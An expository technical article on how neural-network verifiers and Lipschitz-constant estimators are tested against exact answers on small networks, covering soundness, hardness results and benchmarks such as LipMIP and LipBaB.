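# Checking neural-network verifiers and Lipschitz estimators on small and random networks

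## What verification and Lipschitz tools claim, and how a claim can be checked

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. A typical requirement is that an image classifier gives the same label to a photograph and to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. A Lipschitz estimator computes a number for how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Interest in both grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a trained network's answer. Such inputs rarely turn up by chance, so testing on known cases gives no guarantee about other inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, makes this point at the start.

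*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters. But verifiers have bugs, like other programs, and a wrong proof is especially harmful because people stop looking for the failure it has supposedly ruled out. The obvious way to check a verifier is to run it on questions with known answers. Those answers are usually unavailable for large networks, which is why much of this checking is done on networks that are tiny, random or built for the purpose.

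### Instances, margins and Lipschitz constants

A network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. One question put to a verifier, an instance, consists of the network, a region C of allowed inputs, and a requirement on the output. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the requirement as a single function h computed from the network's output, so that every instance has the same form:

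for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

For a classifier, C is usually the set of inputs whose every coordinate is within ε of the corresponding coordinate of a given input x₀, and h is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A point x in C where h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the claim that h is positive on all of C.

The local Lipschitz constant of h over C is the largest value of |h(x) − h(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct points x and y in C (strictly, the supremum, since no pair need attain it). It depends on the measure of distance chosen for ‖x − y‖. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) relates this constant to the gradient. For a smooth function with one output, over a convex region such as a ball or a box, the constant equals the largest size of the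 gradient there, measured in the dual of the norm used for the inputs. The paper extends this result to networks with kinks. Because these networks are piecewise linear, the gradient takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece, and the constant is the largest of their sizes, though the number of pieces may be enormous.

A Lipschitz bound can certify robustness, as a verifier does. Suppose the margin at x₀ is m > 0 and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of h over a ball of radius R around x₀. Moving by δ inside that ball lowers the margin by at most L‖δ‖, so h(x₀ + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of m/L, or of R if R is smaller. Many tools bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores instead of the margin. For that case, Brau and colleagues give a radius of m divided by L · 2^(1/q), where the p-norm measures both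 inputs and scores and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The extra factor is needed because the winning score can fall while its rival rises. It is √2 for Euclidean distance and 2 when distance means the largest change in any coordinate. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a separate constant for each difference of two scores, so it does not need the factor.

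Conversely, a verifier that always settles the question can find a safe radius by bisection, as Brau and colleagues note. The search tests some ε, halves it if the verifier finds a counterexample, and so on.

Overestimating L makes the radius smaller than it needs to be but leaves the guarantee true, while underestimating L makes the guarantee false.

### A network with one input

All of this fits on a network small enough to solve by hand. Write ReLU(t) for max(0, t), the most common activation function in this literature, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Take

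f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2.

This network has one input, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and one output. It clips its input to the interval from 0 to 1. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses this function, under the name "Bound", in a proof about how hard verification is. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, and the activation pattern is the record of which ReLUs are on.

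| Part of the region | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | x | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | on | on | 1 | 0 |

Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off. The fourth, with the first ReLU off and the second on, is impossible here because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. So the table is complete, the output ranges over [0, 1], and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

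AutoLip and SeqLip bound the Lipschitz constant with little compute. AutoLip, from *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), generalizes the oldest Lipschitz bound, which multiplies the constants of the layers. The first layer sends x to the pair (x, x − 1), and its weights (1, 1) have Euclidean norm √2. The last layer has weights (1, −1), again with norm √2, and ReLU has constant 1. The product is 2, twice the true constant, because it combines the worst cases of the two layers, which cannot occur together here. A change in x moves both hidden units in the same direction, whereas the output is most sensitive to the two moving in opposite directions. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refinement, searches over on/off settings between consecutive layers. Here it maximizes |σ₁ − σ₂| with both σ between 0 and 1, which gives 1, the exact answer.

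Interval arithmetic bounds the output by pushing a range through the network step by step. With x in [−1, 2], the first ReLU lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. The bound is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't use the fact that both units receive the same x. An output of −1 would need x ≤ 0 for the first unit and x = 2 for the second. A better relaxation (an easier problem that contains the original one) encloses each ReLU in a triangle, between the function and a straight line above it, and uses the same x for both. This gives [−1/3, 4/3], which is still too wide but much closer to the true range.

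A third approach computes the slope at random points and reports the largest. Each uniform sample has a 2/3 chance of landing on a flat part, so there is a (2/3)^10 chance, about 1.7%, that ten samples all miss the steep part and the approach reports 0.

These numbers can be used to certify a classifier that outputs "high" when f(x) > 1/2. At x = 1.5 the margin is 1/2, and the output changes at x = 0.5, a distance of 1 away. The exact constant gives a certified radius of 0.5, and the layer product gives 0.25. Both are correct because the output stays the same within either radius. Even the exact constant underestimates the distance here, since it assumes the steepest slope all the way to the boundary. From x = 1 the slope is 1 all the way to the boundary, so the certified radius of 0.5 is exact. The unlucky sample, with its slope of 0, would wrongly certify an unlimited radius.

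### False claims, loose bounds and unanswered questions

A tool can fail by making a false claim, giving a true bound too loose to be useful, or running out of time. The standard terms cover some of these failures better than others.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proven when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance. Definitions vary between papers, and the choice affects which verifiers qualify. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it recognizes every true property as true, so a program that answers "proven" to everything is complete under this definition. The paper notes that other terminology is in use. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are genuine. *Algorithms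 for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists termination as a separate property.

An algorithm can be sound in any of these senses and still have an unsound implementation. As Zhou and colleagues note, the code for a method with a correct proof may still contain an error, and a test can only examine the code.

Tightness is how close a valid bound is to the true value. An incomplete verifier can prove a true property only if its bounds are tight enough. For example, the property f(x) > −1/2 on [−1, 2] is true, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1, so a verifier using it should return "unknown". The triangle relaxation gives −1/3, which proves the property. Interval arithmetic can also prove it if the region is split at 0 and at 1, because the lower bound on each of the three parts is 0. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which keeps splitting the region until the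 bounds suffice. Splitting tightens the bounds but increases running time, and in the worst case there are so many parts that the verifier times out.

The same distinction applies to Lipschitz tools. For the little network, an "upper bound" of 0.8 would be false, while 2 is valid but loose. The sampled slope of 0 is an estimate, offered without a guarantee, although it is also a valid lower bound, as is any slope found at an actual point. Dividing a margin by such an estimate instead of an upper bound can give a robustness radius that is too large.

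A test for one of these faults reveals little about the others. A verifier that always returns "unknown" passes every soundness test, and one that always returns "proven" is correct on every instance where the property holds. More realistically, a tool that has been right on a thousand easy instances, where crude bounds suffice, may never have run the splitting code that contains its bug.

### Where the right answer comes from

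Researchers use four sources of ground truth. The most transparent is enumerating the activation patterns, as the table above does. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure. It starts with the whole input space, which the first hidden layer divides into cells. Each cell has its own set of active units, and on each cell the layer is a known linear map. The procedure carries that map to the next layer, divides every cell again, and discards pieces with no interior. After the last layer, each remaining cell has one linear formula for the entire network. Verifying a property then means solving a linear program on each cell (optimizing a linear function under linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist), and finding the Lipschitz constant means taking the largest gradient across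 the cells.

Exact optimization reaches the same answer without visiting every cell. A mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can represent a ReLU exactly. For z = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 2], the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ 2a and z ≤ x + 1 − a. These force z = x when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. (Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation.) Jordan and Dimakis encode the network's gradient in a similar way and compute exact Lipschitz constants to provide a reference for judging other estimators. Troxell and colleagues use a program of this kind to find the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. Any radius below the size of that perturbation gives an instance whose property holds, and a radius just below it gives one whose property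 barely holds.

A reference answer computed by exact optimization is only as reliable as the solver, which is a large piece of software. *No Soundness in the Real World* warns that the solvers behind some verifiers may contain heuristics that break soundness. If the tool under test calls the same solver, the same error could affect both results and go unnoticed.

The remaining two sources require no solving because the answer is chosen before the network is built. Zhou and colleagues train a network to fail at a chosen point, so that any claimed proof is false, and keep that point secret. Troxell and colleagues design the network so that a short mathematical argument shows the property holds. Each method supplies one of the two answers, and both work on networks too large for enumeration.

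When none of these is available, people use substitutes. For Lipschitz constants, they usually bracket the true value between a lower bound, which is the steepest slope anyone has found, and a proven upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, and searched a grid of points for the steepest slope. For the 4-layer network, the grid gave 6.56, SeqLip 21.47 and the layer product 33.04. For the 10-layer network, the values were 17.1, 2,463.44 and 19,248.2. A fine grid comes close to the true value in two dimensions, so the gap here can safely be attributed to the upper bounds. That inference doesn't hold in higher dimensions. On 10-layer convolutional networks for handwritten digits, the steepest slope found by simulated annealing, a randomized search, was 107.8, while the layer product was 4.5 million. The same search had found only 5.77 on the small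 10-layer network where the grid found 17.1, so Scaman and Virmaux suspected that 107.8 was also too low, but nobody could tell how much of the gap came from each bound.

Their table lists a "greedy" version of SeqLip among the upper bounds, but by the strict definition it is an estimate, because it approximates a maximum by local search and can fall short of it. In the 10-layer case it gives 2,463.36, which is 0.08 too low. That error is harmless, but the error may not be harmless on a network where the exact version requires too much computation to run.

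Verifiers are usually checked by comparing their results with those of other verifiers. Troxell and colleagues report that the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses majority voting when numerical tolerances make verifiers disagree, and treats an instance as robust when no participant finds a counterexample. These checks can miss errors. Zhou and colleagues report that in 2023 the verifier Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of a benchmark on which no participant could find a counterexample, and that the claim later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in the use of an external solver.

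### Why exact answers stay small

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns, and a naive exact method may have to check all of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first verifiers designed to avoid this, and tested it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

Most of those patterns do not occur, since the number of linear pieces also depends on the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues give a count on the order of n^(kd) for a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n units each. With one input and one hidden layer, as in the worked example, n units give at most n + 1 pieces, and enumeration is trivial. It becomes impractical as k and d grow, because both are in the exponent. Froese and colleagues also prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis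 (a standard conjecture in complexity theory) holds, no algorithm does essentially better than this enumeration across all networks.

These counts reflect a more general result. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardly anyone expects such fast methods to exist, but no one has proved that they don't. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given region whose output meets given constraints. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the claim was right but the proof was flawed. The repair shows where the difficulty lies.

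To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no argument that a suitable one can be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU is on or off. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and one linear program can check whether a suitable input exists. The hard part is therefore finding the right pattern for the n ReLUs, and if n is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

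The proof that exact verification is NP-hard translates a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all is NP-complete. The network has one input in [0, 1] for each variable. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. "At least one of q₁, q₂, q₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any of them is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The sum over the clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold. The inputs must also be restricted to 0 and 1. The original proof had a component meant to do this, but it allowed every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and require it to be zero. A fast exact verifier could then decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

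Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), it stays NP-complete when every layer has at most four units, if the depth can grow. Removing the ReLUs does make the problem easier, because with only linear units it reduces to a linear program (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026).

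These results concern finding a counterexample. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving there is none is co-NP-complete for several notions of robustness, including one based on Lipschitz bounds. Anyone can check a counterexample that a verifier reports by running the network on it, but there is generally no comparably short way to check a reported proof, and false proofs are the errors that matter most.

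Lipschitz constants are no easier to compute. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient on each linear piece is W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records the activation pattern. Finding the steepest piece means choosing the zeros and ones that make this product largest. Scaman and Virmaux show that with suitable weights this becomes the maximization of a convex quadratic function over a cube, a known NP-hard problem. Later work shows that the problem remains hard under most restrictions that might have made it easier. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves hardness for deep ReLU networks with a single input, and *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves it for networks restricted to convex functions, with Euclidean distance. Froese and colleagues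 give a polynomial-time method for convex networks when distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. For general networks, Jordan and Dimakis prove that even a good approximation is hard to compute in the worst case.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over an infinite family of networks. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, every exact tool has inputs on which its running time grows faster than any polynomial. Those inputs need not include trained or random networks, since the proofs use networks constructed to encode logical formulas. NP-hardness also does not rule out exact verification at any particular size. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their 300-ReLU networks, and found that many ReLUs could be ignored or discarded during the search. A small input region helps for a related reason. In the worked example, both units are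 always on over [1.2, 1.8], so a single activation pattern covers the whole region. Jordan and Dimakis report that mixed-integer solvers usually finish far sooner than the worst case would suggest, but concede that their method is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers.

So the practical limit of exact methods is found by experience, and it moves as solvers improve. This limit biases the evidence. We know the exact answer only for networks on which an exact method finished, and these may well be the networks with few active switches and few linear pieces, where an approximate tool also has the fewest chances to make an error.

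## Exact Lipschitz constants as a yardstick on small networks

When an exact method finishes on a network, its answer shows how far off faster methods are. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis built an exact method called LipMIP and used it to score seven faster ones on networks with between 32 and about 80 ReLUs. LipMIP computes the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. It can measure input changes with either of two norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the constant is the largest sum of the absolute entries of the gradient anywhere in the region. Under the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, the constant is the largest absolute entry of the gradient anywhere in the region.

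### Slopes at the kinks

A ReLU network has no gradient on the boundary between two linear pieces, so Jordan and Dimakis use Clarke's generalized Jacobian. At any input, it contains the gradients of all the pieces that meet there and every weighted average of those gradients. (If the network has several outputs, each gradient becomes a matrix with one row per output.) For a single ReLU, it is 0 to the left of the kink, 1 to the right, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 at the kink. Their first theorem is that the local Lipschitz constant over an open region equals the largest norm of any element of the generalized Jacobian there. A weighted average cannot have a larger norm than the largest gradient in it, so a program can still find the constant from the steepest piece, provided that it gets the slopes at the kinks right.

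That is less certain than it sounds. Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, and at a kink it has to pick some slope for the ReLU. PyTorch and TensorFlow pick 0. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0 both ReLUs are at their kinks. PyTorch gives each of them slope 0, which leaves only the 2x term, and returns 2. With slope 1 for both, the result would be 0. A search that may pick any slope between 0 and 1 for each ReLU, and looks for the steepest result, ends up with twice the true constant. The value 2 belongs to the pattern with both ReLUs off, but no input near 0 produces that pattern, since one ReLU switches on exactly where the other switches off.

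A condition called general position excludes such coincidences. A ReLU's zero set is the set of inputs at which it receives exactly zero. In a network with two inputs, this is normally a bent line, and general position requires that two such lines cross only at isolated points and that three have no point in common. With d inputs, the zero sets of any k ReLUs must meet in a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k, so at most d zero sets can share a point. The identity example violates this condition because it has one input and two ReLUs whose zero sets share the point 0. In general position, if k ReLUs are at their kinks at some input, then 2^k linear pieces meet there, one for each way of setting the k ReLUs on or off. Every combination that can arise in the chain rule then belongs to a real piece, so the chain rule yields exactly the generalized Jacobian.

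Almost every network meets the condition, meaning the exceptions have volume zero in the space of weights and biases. The proof adds one neuron at a time. A new neuron breaks the condition only if its zero set contains one of finitely many existing intersections, and almost any shift of its bias prevents that. Such a shift can also change the Lipschitz constant. If ReLU(−x − 0.01) replaces ReLU(−x) in the identity example, both ReLUs are off between −0.01 and 0, and the slope there really is 2. This changes the function by at most 0.01 but doubles its Lipschitz constant.

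"Almost every" does not cover networks built to a special pattern, such as the common one of setting all biases to zero. Every ReLU in such a network receives zero at the zero input, so all the zero sets pass through the origin. LipMIP could set all the switches independently there and report a slope that no piece has. Jordan and Dimakis drew their random networks by He initialization, a standard way to scale starting weights that people often combine with zero biases. They do not mention the biases, and the region they used for these networks, the unit cube, has the origin as a corner. If the biases were zero, the reference values for the random networks may be too high.

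### Backpropagation as a set of constraints

LipMIP encodes the ordinary, forward calculation of the network as a mixed-integer program, with one on/off variable a for each ReLU, and then adds the backward calculation of the gradient. Apart from fixed linear maps it needs two operations. One sets a to 1 if the ReLU's input x is positive and to 0 if it is negative. When x is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

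l(1 − a) ≤ x ≤ u·a

do this, and leave a free when x = 0. (The paper's appendix prints a different pair, which would forbid every x between −1 and 0 and looks like a misprint.) The other operation multiplies a number x by a switch a. Products of variables are not allowed in a linear program, but four inequalities achieve the same result:

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

With a = 0 the first pair forces y = 0, and with a = 1 the second pair forces y = x.

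Backpropagation starts from the output weights. At each layer it multiplies the current numbers by that layer's switches and then by its weights, until it reaches the input. The switches are the same variables that the forward calculation ties to an actual input, so the solver can't combine settings that never occur together. For the one-input network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on [−1, 2], the gradient is a₁ − a₂. The solver can set a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, which gives slope 1, because every x between 0 and 1 satisfies the constraints. The constraints rule out a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. With more layers, the gradient contains products of switches from different layers, which is why the multiplication step is necessary.

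Finally, the program must encode the norm of the gradient. The absolute value |t| is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and the larger of s and t is s + ReLU(t − s), so both of LipMIP's norms can reuse the same constraints. The Euclidean norm contains squares, which these constraints cannot express exactly. LipMIP therefore does not support the Euclidean norm, for which several of its competitors were designed, and this affects the comparison.

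Jordan and Dimakis compute the limits l and u by running interval arithmetic forward through the network and then backward. They note that this routine is the same as FastLip, one of the seven methods they score. A bug that made the intervals too narrow could make LipMIP exclude the steepest piece and FastLip also come out too low, and comparing the two would not reveal it. Sampling gives a partial check, since a slope at a sampled point that exceeded the "exact" value would expose the error.

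A solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound, but on the random networks this saved little time unless the bound was much looser. An exact answer took 363 seconds on average. Stopping when the solver's upper and lower bounds were within 10% took 356 seconds and gave values 9% too high, while stopping at a gap of 100% took 133 seconds and gave values 92% too high.

### The limit on fast approximation

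Jordan and Dimakis prove that no fast method can guarantee accuracy on all networks if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, so an exact method is worth having even if it takes minutes on 32 ReLUs. The hypothesis states that no algorithm can decide in less than exponential time whether a list of three-condition clauses can be satisfied. Under it, for networks with d inputs and for either norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c > 0, so the guaranteed factor has to grow almost as fast as the number of inputs.

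The proof turns a graph into a network whose steepest slope equals the size of the graph's largest independent set, the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. Even approximating that size is known to be hard. Each vertex becomes an input, which the network clips to the range from −1 to 1. Each vertex also gets a ReLU that switches on only when its own input is close to 1 and its neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so the ReLUs of two neighbours can never be on together. The network divides each ReLU's output by the vertex's number of neighbours plus one, so that every ReLU that is on contributes exactly 1 to the sum of absolute gradient entries. For example, in a graph of three vertices in a row, A–B–C, the largest independent set is {A, C}. When the ReLUs for A and C are on, the gradient is (½, −½, 0) + (0, −½, ½) = (½, −1, ½), whose absolute entries add up to 2, the size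 of that set.

Like the NP-hardness proofs, this one relies on specially built networks, so we have to measure how accurate a fast method is on the networks people train.

### Errors on sixty networks

Jordan and Dimakis made three sets of 20 networks. The first set is random, with layer sizes [16, 16, 16, 2], counting inputs and outputs. They trained the second set to classify 2,000 random points in a ten-dimensional cube, each labelled according to the nearest of 20 "leader" points. These networks have three hidden layers, the last of which is listed with 20 units in one part of the paper and 30 in another. They trained the third set, with layer sizes [784, 20, 20, 20, 2], to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST collection. The region was the unit cube for the first two sets and, for each MNIST network, 20 randomly centred boxes in which every pixel can move by 0.1. In a companion experiment,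 the centres were random points in the cube of all images, which look like static. If the centres were chosen the same way here, the errors describe the networks' behaviour around noise rather than digits.

The simplest competing method takes the steepest gradient found at 1,000 random points. CLEVER estimates the maximum by fitting a statistical distribution to sampled gradients. LipLP is LipMIP with the switches allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, and FastLip bounds the gradient by interval arithmetic. LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant by semidefinite programming, which is optimization over matrices. Its scores come from its tightest variant, which was later found not to guarantee an upper bound. The remaining two methods are greedy SeqLip and the product of the layers' norms. Each score is the average of (estimate − exact) / exact. The scores for trained networks use the ℓ∞ norm,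 while the random-network column comes from the paper's appendix, which repeats the comparison in the ℓ1 norm.

| Method | Intended as | MNIST 1s and 7s (ℓ∞) | Synthetic data (ℓ∞) | Random networks (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 1,000 samples | lower bound | −41.96% | −32.68% | −30.43% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −36.97% | +28.45% | −13.00% |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39.39% | +362.43% | +167.55% |
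| FastLip | upper bound | +63.41% | +388.14% | +167.55% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +113.92% | +39.07% | +559.97% |
| SeqLip, greedy | estimate | +119.53% | +98.98% | +773.38% |
| Product of norms | upper bound | +212.68% | +996.96% | +3,121.51% |

The appendix also has an ℓ1 column for synthetic data, but it lists a 4.18% error for LipMIP relative to itself, so some of its rows are probably misplaced.

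The ranking of FastLip and LipSDP reverses between the two trained sets. On MNIST, FastLip's bound is much closer to the true constant than LipSDP's. On the synthetic data, FastLip's bound is nearly five times the true constant, while LipSDP's is only 39% too high. The input regions probably explain much of this difference. In a small box, many ReLUs never switch, so interval arithmetic introduces little error. Over a whole cube, many more can switch, and the intervals widen from layer to layer. LipSDP bounds the slope over all possible inputs, so a small box does not tighten its bound. But the sets also differ in data, number of inputs and training, and no experiment varied these one at a time.

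CLEVER's estimate is 37% too low on MNIST and 28% too high on the synthetic data, so no fixed correction factor would fix both. Underestimation is the dangerous error, because dividing a margin by a constant that is 37% too low gives a radius 59% larger than the exact constant would justify.

LipMIP, the exact method, averaged 69 seconds on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, while FastLip took 0.002 seconds.

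### Conversions, regions and tolerances

LipSDP bounds the Euclidean length of the gradient. To compare it with LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis multiply its result by √n, where n is the number of inputs, and they treat SeqLip and the product of norms in a similar way. The ℓ∞ constant requires some such factor because the absolute values of the entries in a vector of length 1 can add up to √n, though only when they are all equal. On MNIST the factor is √784 = 28, which is exact only for a network that is equally sensitive to every pixel, including those in the blank margins. For any other network, the comparison counts the looseness introduced by this conversion as error in LipSDP.

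The ℓ1 constant needs no factor, since the largest entry of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length. The paper's appendix nevertheless describes the √n scaling as applying to both norms. If it was applied to the random networks, LipSDP's score includes an unnecessary factor of √16 = 4. Without that factor, the estimate falls from 6.6 to 1.65 times the true constant, an error of 65%, well below FastLip's 168%. The order of the two methods would then reverse on the random networks as well. On MNIST in the ℓ1 norm, the recorded errors are +43% for FastLip and +16,147% for LipSDP. Dividing LipSDP's estimate by 28 reduces its error to about +480%.

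Theory supports the distinction between the two norms. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with He-type random weights, d inputs and L hidden layers. It shows that if the biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, the Euclidean constant over all inputs is, with high probability, √(d·ln(eL)) up to a constant factor. The ℓ1 constant has the same order, and the ℓ∞ constant is larger by a factor of √d. For such networks, converting to ℓ∞ therefore loses at most a constant factor, while the same conversion to ℓ1 overshoots by about √d. The result cannot replace LipMIP as a reference, because a value known only up to an unspecified constant cannot be used to distinguish an error of 40% from one of 400%. It also requires a width of at least dL⁶·ln(eL), up to a constant. For 16 inputs and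 two hidden layers, that is about 1,700 units per layer before applying the constant, compared with 16 in LipMIP's random networks.

LipSDP and SeqLip are also at a disadvantage because they bound the slope over all inputs, while the reference is the slope within a region. Jordan and Dimakis remark that SeqLip could be adapted to a region with little extra computation by leaving out the switches whose state is fixed throughout that region. The table therefore shows which method to use for a local constant in the ℓ∞ norm, but it is a poor guide to how well LipSDP bounds the global Euclidean constant it was designed for. The slack could even hide a false bound, since a number below the true Euclidean constant may, once multiplied by 28, still be well above the smaller local constant.

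Even an "exact" constant can contain numerical error, because solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints. For example, if a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero in the constraint y ≤ u·a, y can still reach 0.1 when u is 10,000. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) presents an exact method whose linear-programming solver has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The paper notes that the solver may, in very rare cases, accept an activation pattern that no input produces, which can make the reported constant too large. Such errors are unlikely to matter when the scores differ by tens or hundreds of percent, but they matter to anyone who uses the exact value in a proof.

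### Sizes that exact methods now reach

Bhowmick and colleagues avoid the norm conversion. Their branch-and-bound program, LipBaB, keeps a list of input regions, each with an upper bound on the slope. It computes each bound by interval arithmetic, letting every undecided switch take any value between 0 and 1. It then splits the region with the highest bound into the part where one undecided ReLU is on and the part where it is off, and uses a linear program to check whether each part contains any input. The search ends when the region with the highest bound has no undecided ReLU left, because its bound is then an actual slope that no other region can exceed. Since the program computes the norm of an ordinary matrix at each step, it works with any p-norm, including the Euclidean one. If the input region contains k linear pieces, the search creates at most 2k − 1 regions, and usually far fewer.

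*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends this method from ReLU to every continuous piecewise linear activation, including those that sort their inputs in groups. Splittgerber first checked the program on the four networks with available exact values from LipBaB, and it reproduced those values to more than ten decimal places in three norms. Agreement to that precision makes a coding error in either program unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the method is correct, because both programs use it.

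The following running times are all for ReLU networks, but they were measured on different computers. LipMIP's time is for the ℓ∞ norm, and the others are for the Euclidean norm.

| Layer sizes | ReLUs | Region | Program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | 60 | each pixel ± 0.1 | LipMIP | 69 s on average |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 90 | box of side 0.1 | LipBaB | 79 s |
| 9, 16, 16, 1 | 32 | all inputs | ExLipBaB | 21 s |
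| 11, 12, 12, 1 | 24 | all inputs | ExLipBaB | 37 s |
| 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 44 | all inputs | ExLipBaB | 10.9 hours |
| 11, 24, 24, 1 | 48 | all inputs | ExLipBaB | unfinished after 12 hours |

The number of ReLUs alone is a poor predictor of run time. LipBaB took just over a minute on a network with 90 ReLUs in a small box, while ExLipBaB took almost 11 hours on one with 44 over the whole input space. Splittgerber varied the region on a network with the last row's layer sizes but a sorting activation. A box reaching 0.1 in each direction from the origin took 5 seconds and gave a constant of 3.32. A box reaching 0.4 took 136 seconds and gave 4.12, and the whole space took about six minutes and gave 4.23. He also found that the data set mattered more than the size of the network, probably because harder data lead to more linear pieces. He expects branch and bound to work on only the smallest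 convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound on the local constant by semidefinite programming, then use the dual problem, a companion optimization problem, to test whether the bound is exact. If the test succeeds, the bound can serve as a reference value without any search through activation patterns. If it fails, the upper bound still holds, but there is no indication of how loose it is. The semidefinite programs also become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the paper adds a way to reduce the network first.

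Exact constants are therefore available for networks with tens of ReLUs, and perhaps around a hundred if the region is small. They can be used to catch false upper bounds and to measure how loose valid ones are. On the 24-ReLU network in the table, the tightest variant of LipSDP returned an upper bound of 1.30, which is below the true constant of 1.74 that Splittgerber computed.

### From small networks to large ones

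Jordan and Dimakis hoped that exact methods would serve as benchmarks for faster ones, whose measured accuracy "may then be extrapolated to larger networks". Such extrapolation requires a method's relative error to stay roughly constant or change predictably as networks grow, but the results so far suggest that it does neither.

The clearest evidence comes from LipBaB, which computes a first upper bound by interval arithmetic before any splitting and the exact constant by the end. In the Euclidean norm, the first bound was 30% too high on a network with 10 ReLUs, 37% with 25, 154% with 45 and 618% with 90. Each figure comes from a single network, and the smallest network used different data and a larger box, so the figures do not establish how the error grows with size. But extrapolating from the two smallest networks would have given an expected error of perhaps 50% or 100% on the largest.

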